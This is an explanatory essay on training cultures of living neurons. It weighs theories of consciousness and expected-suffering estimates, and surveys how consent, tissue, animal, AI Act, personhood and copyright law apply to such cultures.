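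The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), sorts biological naturalists by what they think computers lack. Those who think computers can't reach the behaviour or broad cognitive abilities that consciousness requires have to identify the missing ability and show that computers will never have it, even at the level of a frog. Others think a computer could do everything a frog does and still feel nothing, so they have to explain why consciousness makes no difference to anything psychological.

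Schwitzgebel also argues that alien intelligent life has plausibly evolved in many materials, and that it would be strange if only creatures with our chemistry were conscious. This argument counts against the view that consciousness requires carbon. It is weaker against Seth, who ties consciousness to life but not specifically to carbon, because the aliens would presumably be alive.

### Integrated information and the wiring underneath

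Integrated information theory rejects functionalism without favouring biology, because it ties experience to physical cause and effect. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small systems that do the same job, such as opening a tollbooth gate after eight coins. They have the same inputs and outputs, but their internal causes and effects differ, so the theory assigns them different structures of experience.

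The same reasoning applies to a computer that simulates a brain. Its program may represent billions of interacting neurons, but its physical circuits are connected quite differently. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the machine would probably divide into many small parts whatever software it ran, and would be unconscious even while simulating a brain in extraordinary detail. An artificial silicon brain whose physical structure closely resembled a natural one would be conscious as we are.

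Kanai and Ma question how the theory chooses its units. They argue that treating transistors as a computer's basic parts is a choice imposed from outside, and that a combination of many hardware elements might better capture the machine's own organisation. They also question, without claiming to refute, the rule that a system can be conscious at only one scale. Without that rule, a simulated brain could have experiences at the scale of its simulated neurons, whether or not it had any at the scale of its transistors.

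*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) predicts that whichever theory better explains consciousness in humans will prevail. More capable AI won't settle which theory is right, and presumably neither will cultured neurons that play Pong better.

### Four ways to train

Four cases help separate what a system is made of from how it is organised. In the first, which is possible only in principle, neurons serve as logic gates and run a language model that has already been trained. In the second, a culture learns a game through changes in its own connections. The third is an exact simulation of that culture on an ordinary computer. The fourth is a hybrid like the Doom system, assuming that most of its learning happens in software.

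| Case | Functionalism | Seth's biological naturalism | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as logic gates | Same status as the model on silicon, as far as the model is concerned | Alive, but that isn't enough | Depends on the wiring; a computer-like layout would probably break into small parts |
| Culture that learns by itself | Depends on its organisation, which looks too simple | Alive, but with no body to keep going | Probably a very small degree of experience |
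| Exact simulation of that culture | Same as the culture | No experience | Nothing like the culture's experience |
| Hybrid | The tissue and the software each need assessing, and so does the whole | Only the tissue could count | Probably the tissue alone, to a very small degree |

If neurons served as logic gates to run a language model, functionalists would expect the model to have the same experiences, if any, as it has on silicon. Whether the neurons themselves can feel is a separate question. Chalmers makes a similar point about a person who carries out a brain's processes by hand using notes on paper. He thinks that if the notes preserve the brain's organisation, there will be experience, but it won't belong to the person doing the work.

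So if this machine produced the sentence "I am in pain", that would not be evidence of how the cells felt, because the sentence would come from the model's weights, as it does on silicon. The tissue might even be less brain-like than an ordinary culture, because engineers would have to suppress most of the spontaneous activity and loops that neurons develop when left alone to make the gates work.

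Schneider, in *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, argues instead that a language model running on a sentient system would have impressive linguistic abilities and some degree of sentience. That is true of the machine as a whole if the material was sentient to begin with. But rearranging neurons into logic gates might remove whatever made them sentient. Even if the neurons stayed sentient, the model's words might not express what they feel.

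**A culture that learns** has the same kind of cells as the gates, but they are organised differently. None of the three views implies that its learning makes it conscious. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, told Undark that organoids lack the right architecture to be brains, much as a broom closet isn't a skyscraper. The comparison applies even more to a flat culture. The bioethicist Alta Charo reasons the same way in KIOS's report about Pașca's model of the pain pathway, which lacks the circuitry to feel pain. Both are judging how the cells are organised, since the cells are human neurons in either case.

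**An exact simulation**, which nobody could build today, is the only case here that changes the material but keeps the organisation, so it is where the theories disagree most clearly.

Seth compares a simulated culture to a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet. The simulation would be certain to have any experiences the culture has only if computation is sufficient for experience, which functionalists have to show. Kanai and Ma reply that calling something a simulation doesn't determine whether it has experiences. Their test is whether the computer contains real internal states that affect one another as the original's do. Weakening one simulated synapse, for example, should change the later simulated spikes as it would in the dish. A giant table that listed the right output for every possible input would play the same game but fail this test, because it has no synapse to weaken.

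No copy would be perfect, so they also assume that experience is stable:

difference in experience ≤ L · difference in organisation

where L is a fixed number. If L is modest, a slightly inaccurate simulation has nearly the same experience. If tiny physical details can make a large difference to experience, the simulation has to include them.

*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) rejects moral status for any such simulation because software can be copied, paused and reset, whereas an organism lives through each moment once. This difference does affect what counts as harm, since deleting a program with a backup is less final than killing a culture. But restoring the backup wouldn't undo pain that had already happened, and people would still feel if someone found a way to copy them. Copying could even increase the potential harm, because Kanai and Ma count two simulations with the right organisation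 as two instances of the process, and by that count a company running a thousand simulations would have a thousand instances.

In a hybrid such as a Doom-style system, the cells are the same as in a culture that learns by itself, and the electrodes can deliver the same pulses. The difference is in the surrounding system, where trained software performs much of the task. Tissue that learns nothing could still be wronged, because if random pulses hurt, they hurt whether or not the cells learn from them. The moral question is what the stimulation feels like, if anything, and we can't answer it by finding where the learning happens.

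Under integrated information theory, the tissue and the computer probably don't form one conscious system, because the electrodes connect them far more weakly than synapses connect the neurons to each other. A functionalist could take the software more seriously as a candidate for consciousness, but the small networks in the Doom code are poor candidates under any current theory.

### Worrying about the dish but not the chatbot

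Someone can consistently worry about a dish of neurons and not about a far more capable language model. A newborn baby can do very little, yet it matters morally, so capability can't be the only test. A biological naturalist has a reason to treat the dish as at least the right kind of thing to be conscious. Integrated information theory gives a different reason, which is that the neurons are connected in dense physical loops.

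Schneider attributes chatbots' claims to have feelings to their training on vast amounts of human writing about feelings. She finds systems made from neuron cultures more troubling because they share the brain's substrate and organising principles. Her explanation of the chatbots' claims removes one reason for thinking that chatbots are conscious, though it doesn't show that they aren't. She goes too far when she writes that the biological systems "exhibit at least a basic level of consciousness". Later in the same essay she places them in a "grey zone", which fits the evidence better.

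If a dish of neurons deserves moral concern because it contains living neurons, the same reason applies more strongly to mice and probably to flies, which have complete nervous systems and bodies to look after. *Organoid Ethical Typology* argues that labs should treat potentially sentient organoids on a par with other sentient research subjects, such as animals. Someone who accepts routine experiments on mice but wants to ban cultures that play Pong needs to give another reason, such as the cells' human origin or the donor's wishes.

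A functionalist can also consistently hold the reverse position, that a large language model has more of the right organisation than a flat culture of neurons does. Schwitzgebel points out that most leading scientific candidates for what consciousness needs, such as a global workspace or the monitoring of one's own mental states, look like things that ordinary computers could achieve. A flat culture has no known equivalent of either.

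It would be inconsistent to dismiss either the dish as "only cells responding to pulses" or the chatbot as "only multiplying numbers" while taking the other seriously. Each phrase describes the parts but not how they work together, and a similar phrase would fit a human brain. Comparing a dish with a chatbot also can't show that the material matters, because the two differ in organisation, size, history and training as well.

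### Training without knowing which theory is right

A company can't wait for philosophers to agree before it trains anything. In a draft of his book *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that neither the experts nor society as a whole knows whether AI systems are conscious, or will know soon. A trainer can still estimate the chance that a system suffers by considering each theory in turn:

P(suffers) = Σ P(theory) · P(suffers | theory)

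These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a trainer gives functionalism a 50% chance of being right, biological naturalism 30% and integrated information theory 20%. The trainer thinks a certain culture has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering if functionalism is right, and a 1 in 100 chance if either of the other two theories is right.

| | Functionalism (50%) | Biological naturalism (30%) | Integrated information (20%) | Total |
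|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living culture | 0.05% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.55% |
| Exact simulation | 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0.05% |

By the trainer's estimates, the culture is 11 times as likely to suffer as its exact simulation, even though the trainer thinks functionalism is the most likely theory. So the material can matter to a decision even if it doesn't matter to moral status. Only someone certain of functionalism, or of another theory that treats the two alike, could ignore the material. Training the culture can also be the better choice if the alternative is running many simulations, because a thousand copies would include an expected 0.5 sufferers, about 90 times the single culture's 0.0055.

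Nobody has good values to put into this formula, and small changes in the guesses can reverse the result. The formula is more useful for finding precautions that make sense on several theories. For example, if a small program can do a task as well as a culture, using the program removes the moral worry for biological naturalists and adds almost none for functionalists. Substituting a program doesn't help when the research is about the neurons themselves. A lab could then look for the weakest feedback that still works, and leave out strong random pulses if milder ones train the culture equally well.

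In *Playing Brains* (2023), Milford, Shaw and Starke argue for caution based on the free-energy principle, which was also the Pong team's starting point. Some scientists have built a theory of consciousness on this principle. Under that theory, Milford and colleagues say, the Pong culture may well not be conscious, but refined versions of it very possibly could be. They worry particularly about artificial suffering. If a later system felt unpredictability as unpleasant, punishing its misses with random pulses would mean training it through discomfort.

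Kagan and colleagues reject a precautionary ban. According to Milford and colleagues, they argue that stopping research without evidence of consciousness could itself be unethical, given the research's potential benefits. This argument is strong against bans but much weaker against simple precautions, such as testing a gentler pulse. Seth warns that caring for systems that feel nothing takes attention and resources from people and animals that do. Devoting substantial resources to the comfort of today's flat cultures would probably be a mistake for that reason, but a trainer would have good reason to pause before connecting a mature, multi-region organoid to a simulated body.

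## How does the law treat training on living neurons?

No statute in the United States, the European Union, Britain or Australia seems to protect a neuron culture for its own sake. The laws that affect training one protect others, such as the people who donated the cells, laboratory animals, and authors whose books are used as training data. Legislators wrote most of these laws without neuron cultures in mind, and no court has yet applied any of them to trained neurons, so lawyers can often make only a reasonable guess about how they apply.

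### From the donor's arm to the cell line

US rules on human-subjects research protect the person who donated the cells. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded studies, defines a human subject as "a living individual" from whom researchers take specimens, or whose identifiable specimens or information they use. A lab that draws blood to make stem cells therefore normally needs the donor's informed consent. The rule usually doesn't cover a lab that buys an established cell line and has no way to identify the donor. The culture itself isn't a human subject, because a dish of living human cells isn't an individual. The rule also doesn't apply to most research that companies fund themselves.

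The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes a similar gap in British law in its May 2026 report, *Neural organoids*. The Human Tissue Act 2004, which applies outside Scotland, requires consent to store and use cells from a living person's body for research, but it excludes material that a lab creates outside the body. The Act therefore covers a blood sample but not the stem cells or neurons that a lab makes from it. The embryo regulator likewise loses its authority once a lab takes an embryo apart to make a cell line. The council finds the gap in the 2004 Act unsurprising because Parliament was responding to scandals over hospitals that had kept patients' organs.

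In Australia, each state and territory has its own human tissue act. New South Wales defines tissue to include substances extracted from the human body or forming part of it, according to Mondaq's *Reforming Australian human tissue laws*. A neuron grown from a reprogrammed blood cell was never in anyone's body, so it may fall outside this definition. Australia's main ethics guideline, the National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research, is broader and counts cell lines as human specimens. But as a guideline, it binds institutions mainly through their research funding.

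Even where the law requires consent, donors usually give it in general terms, for research not yet planned. Someone who signed a general consent form ten years ago may have lawfully agreed to the use of their cells in a culture that plays Doom. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that biocomputing would have been hard to foresee even a few years ago. Participants at the Asilomar Conference expected some donors to object that biocomputing creates artificial life or human-machine hybrids, but they couldn't agree on how specific consent should be.

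Two more demanding models are tiered consent, in which donors choose from a list of permitted uses, and dynamic consent, in which researchers ask donors again when a new use arises. Both cost more to run, and some donors would prefer never to hear from the lab again. Withdrawing consent also tends to be impractical once a lab has turned the cells into a cell line. The council recommends that consent forms mention neural organoids wherever such a use is realistic. That would be sensible and inexpensive, but it wouldn't help donors whose cells are already in storage.

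Donors rarely own what a lab makes from their cells. In the leading US case, *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had turned cells from a leukaemia patient's spleen into a patented cell line. The California Supreme Court ruled that the patient, John Moore, had no property claim to the cells, but could sue the doctor for failing to disclose his research and financial interests. A donor whose cells ended up in a CL1 would probably have no property claim either, at least in California. In Britain, inventors can patent organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells, but not inventions that require the destruction of human embryos.

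### The chief executive's neurons

Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, told The Guardian that he was the main donor for the company's Doom cultures. NDTV quotes him as saying, "They're my brain cells, actually, at least most of them are". The company made the neurons by reprogramming his ordinary adult cells. Few donors can have understood the intended use better, so this avoids the problem of using cells from someone who never expected them to end up in a computer.

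It leaves other questions open. Chong's remark implies that some of the neurons came from other people, but does not indicate what they agreed to. If he left the company, his right to take the cell line would presumably depend on a contract. A customer with a living culture could in principle sequence his DNA, much of which his relatives share. The arrangement also would not work as a general model, because employees may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks for cells.

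Every Australian jurisdiction restricts trade in human tissue. According to Mondaq, five of them exempt tissue processed for therapeutic, medical or scientific purposes. Victoria, where Cortical Labs is based, is not one of the five, and it also prohibits advertising for trade in tissue without a minister's approval. If lab-grown neurons counted as tissue, a company that sells them on a chip could have a legal problem. They probably don't count, for the same reason as in New South Wales, but this is an inference from the definition.

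Australia's rules may soon change. The terms of reference for the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Review of Human Tissue Laws* (2025) include consent, the cost of manufacturing and supplying tissue, and emerging technologies. According to the commission, the government has until 25 November 2026 to table the commission's final report in parliament. A clear statement on whether "tissue" includes cells grown from reprogrammed cells would resolve much of the uncertainty for Cortical Labs.

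### Embryos, animals and organoids from a supplier

Laws on embryos restrict where stem cells may come from. Germany, for example, allows researchers to import and use embryonic stem cells only from lines made before May 2007. In the US, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment restricts federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. Neither rule applies to cultures made from reprogrammed adult cells, such as the Doom cultures.

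Animal law also doesn't cover neurons in a dish. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act protects living vertebrates other than humans, and cephalopods such as octopuses. An organoid made of mouse neurons isn't a vertebrate, so a British lab could train one to balance a pole without an animal licence. Rules on animals do apply if the lab breeds or kills mice to obtain the cells. If researchers transplanted the same organoid into a rat's brain, they would need a licence and a review, in which the reviewers would consider the rat's welfare.

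Liu and colleagues needed no new ethical approval for the Bristol Braille study, IBTimes UK reports, because the organoids already existed and came from a commercial supplier, FinalSpark. This is reasonable as far as the donor is concerned, since the experiment took nothing more from them. But the same reasoning would exempt any experiment on a supplier's organoid, whether it lasted half a second or several months, and whatever feedback the tissue received. That doesn't matter much for the Bristol organoids, which got no feedback, but it would be a poor rule for a joined organoid with a working brainstem.

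The study also crossed a border, since the researchers were in England and the organoids were on a Swiss company's platform. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that British tissue banks refuse overseas requests for uses that British law or ethical standards wouldn't allow. That recommendation wouldn't affect a study like Bristol's, where the tissue stays abroad and the experimenters connect to it over the internet.

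### Who might oversee the work instead?

The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes the most widely used guidelines in the field. The 2021 edition sorts research into categories, from work that needs little or no specialised review to work that nobody should do, and places ordinary organoid research in a dish in the least restricted category. It leaves ethical concerns to the scientists, who "should be aware of any ethical issues that may arise" as organoids become more complex.

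The ISSCR's August 2025 update dealt with embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that imitate early embryos. Progress Educational Trust's *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis* reports that the update extended review of these models and prohibited using them for ectogenesis (growing a fetus outside the womb). The update was targeted and doesn't appear to have changed the rules for game-playing neurons. Someone at Asilomar pointed out that the society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years.

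China went further in April 2025, issuing what the Nuffield council believes are the first ethics guidelines specifically for organoids. They call for specialised review committees, dynamic consent, and several ways to check for signs of consciousness, including recording electrical activity. They don't yet give numerical thresholds, so a lab that records possible signs of consciousness can't tell from the guidelines when to stop.

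Participants at the Asilomar Conference discussed what a permanent international body might do. Existing committees review one proposal at a time, so none would notice if many small advances in different labs added up to something worrying. Participants wanted someone to monitor the whole field and decide what would trigger mandatory ethical review, such as a certain combination of size, complexity and function. They agreed that monitoring was urgent but not on who should do it or pay for it.

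In Britain, the Nuffield council considers new legislation premature because organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. It proposes that regulators, tissue banks, funders and journal editors write joint guidance listing possible markers of sentience that would call for closer scrutiny. It also wants universities and companies to log every project that uses neural organoids. The British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026) describes early discussions of this work in July, after a meeting the council convened.

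A log kept by research institutions would include the Bristol study but miss independent developers who rent cultures from home, as Sean Cole and the maker of BioLLM did. The council notes that FinalSpark doesn't require users to disclose what they intend to do with its organoids. Companies that rent out tissue could identify most of the missing projects by asking customers what they plan to do, since every customer's pulses already go through the companies' machines.

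### Is a culture on a chip an AI system?

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Under this definition, the system may adapt after deployment, and its objectives may be explicit or implicit. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments.

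The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret "machine-based" to include quantum computers and "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that using living neurons exempts its system from the Act, particularly as the CL1 also contains ordinary electronics.

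The inference condition is harder to meet because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the European Commission also excludes some uses of established methods such as linear regression. The table applies the main conditions to three kinds of system, and its answers are interpretations of the guidelines.

| Condition | Pong culture with fixed software | Doom system | Reservoir with a linear readout |
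|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Some autonomy | Yes, nobody chooses each move | Yes | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Yes if the tissue learns, otherwise doubtful | Yes, through PPO | Arguable |
| Outputs that can influence an environment | Moves a paddle | Controls a player | Labels a pattern or produces a signal |

The guidelines list reinforcement learning among the techniques that enable inference, and Kagan and colleagues say the Pong cultures learned from feedback. If they are right, the cultures probably meet the inference condition. If the pulses only changed the tissue's state temporarily, it is less clear that anything in the system infers how to play. A culture's legal classification could therefore depend on the same missing control experiments as the claim that it learned. The Doom system meets the condition regardless of what its neurons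 do, because it includes trained software.

Applying the Act would change little for today's experiments. It exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and playing Pong isn't one of the high-risk uses that carry the heaviest duties. Those duties would apply to a culture that helped screen job applicants, but they would protect the applicants, not the neurons.

### Could a culture be a legal person?

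Several US states have passed laws to stop AI from becoming a legal person, an entity that can hold its own rights and duties, as a company can. Idaho did so in 2022. Utah followed in 2024 with a list of things that cannot be legal persons, including "artificial intelligence", "an inanimate object" and "a nonhuman animal". A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including learning, that produces outputs by computational methods.

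A complete CL1 running a trained program would probably meet the Ohio definition, because it is a system that includes software. The neurons alone fit less obviously, because someone could argue that tissue that learns isn't simulating learning and that its spikes aren't the output of a computational method. Human neurons are neither inanimate nor a nonhuman animal, so those terms in Utah's law don't cover them. A mouse organoid isn't an animal in the usual sense, but a court might find it easier to exclude than human neurons.

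A culture that fell outside all these definitions still wouldn't be a person, because a ban on granting personhood to some things doesn't grant it to everything else. Federal law defines words such as "person" and "human being" to include every member of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive, but a culture is grown, not born. In 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful-death law, but a layer of neurons, unlike an embryo, can't develop into a baby. A legislature would have to create a new category for cultures, as legislatures once did for companies. Until then a culture is property, and if a robot dog that it steers injures someone, the injured person has to sue the people or companies behind it.

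### Putting a novel into a culture

Suppose a company trains a culture of neurons on copyrighted novels. It saves the books on a computer, and an encoder turns the words into pulses. The pulses may change some synapses, and the system produces text. No culture has learned to write this way. No court has ruled on any of these steps in a case where living neurons were trained, but existing law settles some of them.

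Saving the novels as digital files, which doesn't involve the neurons, is the step most likely to cause legal trouble. A digital file is a copy, so the company needs permission or a legal exception. The main US exception is fair use. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Two California judges applied it to language models in June 2025, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found fair use on the evidence before him, but warned that large amounts of AI-written text could harm authors enough to change the result in another case.

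The two judges disagreed about comparisons with human learning. Alsup wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria rejected the analogy, because teaching children doesn't give one person the means to produce countless competing works with very little time or effort.

Living neurons probably wouldn't strengthen Alsup's analogy for a company, since his argument depends on what the learner goes on to produce, and a language model satisfied it without any neurons. Chhabria's objection concerns the quantity of output, where a culture has an advantage only because it is slow. At BioLLM's pace of three seconds a token, a culture would need about five days without a break to produce one long novel.

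Both California decisions come from trial courts. The Third Circuit, the first federal appeals court to consider fair use in AI training, ruled on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. ROSS had built a search tool to compete with the legal database Westlaw. It trained the tool on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The court ruled against ROSS, even though the tool's users never saw the headnotes.

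ROSS argued that the law allows copying as an intermediate step. The judges replied that this holds only when copying is necessary to reach material that copyright doesn't protect, and that ROSS could have used the court opinions themselves, which are free. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," they wrote, in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. So a company couldn't defend itself merely by showing that copying the novels onto its computer was an intermediate step in training the neurons.

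The Third Circuit also counted the harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as AI training data. Nobody seems to sell licences for training neurons, but a court could easily treat them as part of the same market. If a culture powered a search tool that copied Westlaw's headnotes to compete with Westlaw, its owner would probably lose, as ROSS did. A culture that wrote new stories would be a different case, because the decision leaves open whether companies may train generative models on books, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*.

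The law also depends on where the computer is. Cortical Labs has its machines in Melbourne and Singapore. Australia has no general fair-use defence, only narrower exceptions. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (Piper Alderman, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has recommended new ways to compensate copyright holders whose work trains large language models, but the recommendations aren't law. Singapore allows copying for computational data analysis, even by businesses, and its statute gives the example of using a work to improve how "a computer program" functions. The neurons, unlike the encoder and decoder, aren't a computer program, so the exception might protect a company less securely if it trained only the tissue than if it trained ordinary software.

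### Pulses, synapses and the definition of a copy

The pulses that the encoder uses to send the novel to the neurons are almost certainly not further copies of it. Under section 101 of the US Copyright Act, a work is fixed in a copy if it is "sufficiently permanent or stable" for someone to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration". In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, a 2008 case about remote video recorders, a federal appeals court held that data held in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds did not meet this test. A typical pulse on the CL1 is much shorter, at 0.0004 seconds.

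A record of the pulses might be a copy of the novel. If the encoder gives every word its own pattern of pulses and the computer saves the list of patterns, the file is a copy in code, because anyone with the key can turn it back into the novel. If the encoder discards most of the information, as one for a few dozen electrodes may well do, nobody could recover the text from the record.

The most speculative possibility is that a culture's synapses could hold a copy of a work. The Act defines copies as "material objects" in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. This definition doesn't exclude living tissue. Changes in a culture can easily last longer than 1.2 seconds, even if they fade as quickly as the pole-balancing organoids' training did. Retrieving the work is the greater obstacle,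 because nobody can read a sentence from a culture's synapses, and no experiment has shown that a culture can store one.

An author who claimed otherwise would have to make the system produce passages from the novel and then show that they came from the tissue. In a set-up like BioLLM, an ordinary language model generates all the candidate words, so any page the system reproduced would most likely come from that model's weights. The author could ask for the same test with an untrained culture, and if the page still appeared, the copy would be in the software.

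Courts have begun to decide whether the weights of ordinary AI models can contain copies of copyrighted works, and two European courts reached different conclusions in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts could make the models output them. It didn't matter that the models stored the lyrics as numerical values. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator wasn't an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because its weights didn't store them.

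The rulings apply different laws to different facts, and both come from courts of first instance. They suggest that a culture might infringe copyright if people could get recognisable passages of the novel out of it, but probably would not if the novel had only changed how it responds. The London judge also accepted that something intangible can be an "article", which British law can treat as an infringing copy when someone imports it. A chip with neurons on it is tangible, so it is plainly an article. If a company shipped a trained culture from Melbourne to London, the dispute would be about whether the culture contained the novel.

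A court might be less tolerant of a culture that stores a copyrighted work than of a person who has memorized one, because a company owns the culture and can sell it. Someone who learns a poem by heart presumably stores it in synapses too, but nobody treats that person's brain as an illegal copy, and Alsup thought it unthinkable to charge people each time they recall a book from memory. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which would be easy to do with a culture but impossible with a person's brain.

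The law on output is more settled. Reproducing substantial passages from a protected novel without permission or an exception infringes copyright, whether the copy comes from neurons, model weights or a photocopier. A new story that borrows only a genre or general style doesn't infringe.

But the company may not be able to claim copyright in that story. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the author of a work must be a human being, and a culture isn't one, even if all its cells are human. A person who chose and rewrote enough of the text could claim copyright in their own contribution. Chong couldn't claim it just for supplying the cells, since he wouldn't have written any of the text.
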